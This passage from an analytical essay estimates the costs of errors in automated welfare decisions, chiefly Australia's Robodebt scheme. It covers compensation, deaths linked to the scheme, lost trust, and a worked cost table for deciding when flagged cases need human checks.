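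The commission found that it became apparent at the beginning of 2017 that the scheme was probably illegal. The department had carried out only 19% of the reviews by then. It carried out the other 928,751 over the next 34 months, about 27,000 a month. If errors and compensation were spread evenly over the reviews, each of those months added roughly A$13 million in compensation, and stopping in early 2017 would have avoided about A$440 million of the A$543 million.

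The department could have estimated *e* in advance. The commission concluded from the results of the department's 2015 pilot that about 60% of the planned reviews would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate. That rate would have produced about 520,000 such debts from the 866,857 mismatches in the original plan, close to the 470,000 the department eventually raised from a larger number of reviews.

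The cost of re-examination is harder to estimate. Whiteford reports that the 2019 court ruling left staff with more than 500,000 debts to recalculate by hand. The government avoided much of this work by cancelling all the averaged debts, though it still had to identify them. Cancelling a debt can save an organisation money if re-examining it would cost more than the organisation is likely to recover. Deciding on compensation is also expensive. The administrators of the 2025 settlement estimate their costs at A$56.9 million, or about A$455 per claimant.

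The formula gives a minimum because it includes only the cost of wrong decisions. It leaves out the largest item in Robodebt's accounts, the A$971 million. An organisation that has to withdraw a system also loses much of what it spent on building and running it, and may have to pay for inquiries and lawsuits.

### Deaths, distress and lost trust

The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the government pursued them for debts. It knew of another death that appeared to have resulted from a letter in 2017. Beach writes that there are many documented deaths connected to Robodebt. The 2025 settlement lets people close to someone who died claim for their own psychiatric illness, if the debt contributed materially to the death. No sensible value of *h* includes a death, and averaging one over thousands of cases would hide it. An organisation should therefore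 report deaths and serious injuries separately, and treat a credible link to even one as a reason to stop the system and investigate.

Settlements are also a poor measure of distress. Beach called the suffering "immeasurable and ongoing". The 2020 settlement paid about A$104 million, although people had already suffered much of the same harm by then. The later settlement provided another A$440 million, mainly because new evidence had strengthened their legal case. The caps in 2025 also limited what the government would pay, whatever a person had lost.

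Even people who disproved a debt had to spend time doing so. If each of the 1.15 million reviews took the recipient three hours (an assumed figure), the total was about 2,000 years of full-time work. This work did not appear in the department's budget, and the scheme was meant to save money partly by moving it from staff to recipients.

The commission did not try to measure the wider harm to the economy and society, including lost trust. Lost trust can make later checks less accurate. Someone who has received a false demand may ignore the next letter, and a system that treats silence as evidence will make another mistake. People may also stop claiming benefits they are entitled to, which would look like a saving in the accounts. A department could check for this by comparing the later claims of people who received false demands with those of similar people who did not.

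### The cost of missing real overpayments

A benefits agency can wrongly act against a claimant, but it can also leave a real overpayment in place, which takes money from other public spending. Robodebt's reviews did find real overpayments, since the debts of 202,000 people rested on their own payslips and records. HMRC also expects large savings from its travel data, even though most of its first suspensions were wrong. The royal commissioner described welfare fraud as minuscule, but honest mistakes also cause overpayments.

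For each case that the software flags, an agency can act at once, leave the case alone, or have a person check it first. Suppose wrongful action causes £500 of harm, a missed overpayment costs £1,000 and a check costs £30 and always gives the right answer. The best choice depends on how likely the flag is to be correct:

| Chance that the overpayment is real | Average cost of acting at once | Average cost of leaving it alone | Cost of checking first |
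|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | £490 | £20 | £30 |
| 50% | £250 | £500 | £30 |
| 97% | £15 | £970 | £30 |

With these figures, checking first is cheapest when the chance is between 3% and 94%. Below 3%, the agency would spend more on checks than it would recover, and above 94%, wrongful action is rare enough to cost less than checking.

Robodebt's designers assumed that hundreds of thousands of old mismatches must contain hundreds of thousands of debts. But the commission thought that staff had probably already recovered most of the money by reviewing the strongest cases each year. An agency that reviews its strongest cases first should expect to recover less from each additional one, so it cannot estimate what remains by multiplying the average recovery from past reviews by the number of files left. Reviewing a random sample of the remaining files would show whether they are worth pursuing.

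The table gives equal weight to a pound taken from a family and a pound lost by the state. That is hard to defend when the family may need the money for rent. If the agency gives harm to the family three times as much weight, acting at once becomes cheapest only when the chance that the person owes the debt is above 98%. However high that chance is, a public body may not take the money without the proof the law requires. The calculation can help an agency decide which cases to investigate, but it can't establish that a particular person owes a debt.

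### Decisions that need little checking

For some decisions, regular checks would cost more than the errors. Suppose software sorts 10,000 emails a month among an office's teams and sends 2% to the wrong one. A colleague forwards each misdirected email within minutes, which costs about £1 in staff time. This corrects the mistake, so nobody has to re-examine old emails and *r* is zero. The errors cost about £200 a month, whereas checking 150 emails would cost £4,500. The office could instead count how many emails staff forward and investigate if the number rises.

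This works only if someone notices every mistake and can undo it completely. Wrongly stopping a benefit can't be completely undone, because repaying the money later doesn't undo a missed rent payment. If the office keeps paying while it asks for evidence, it can safely check fewer flags before sending the letters.

An estimate of a small average cost can also leave out a few serious errors. Suppose one misdirected email in 100 concerns an urgent deadline, and the delay costs the sender £2,000. The average harm rises from £1 to £21, and the monthly cost from £200 to £4,200, almost as much as the monthly check costs. The office can check some kinds of email more closely than others, though. It can have the software send any message that mentions a court date or an eviction straight to a person, and regularly search the remaining emails for urgent ones the software missed.
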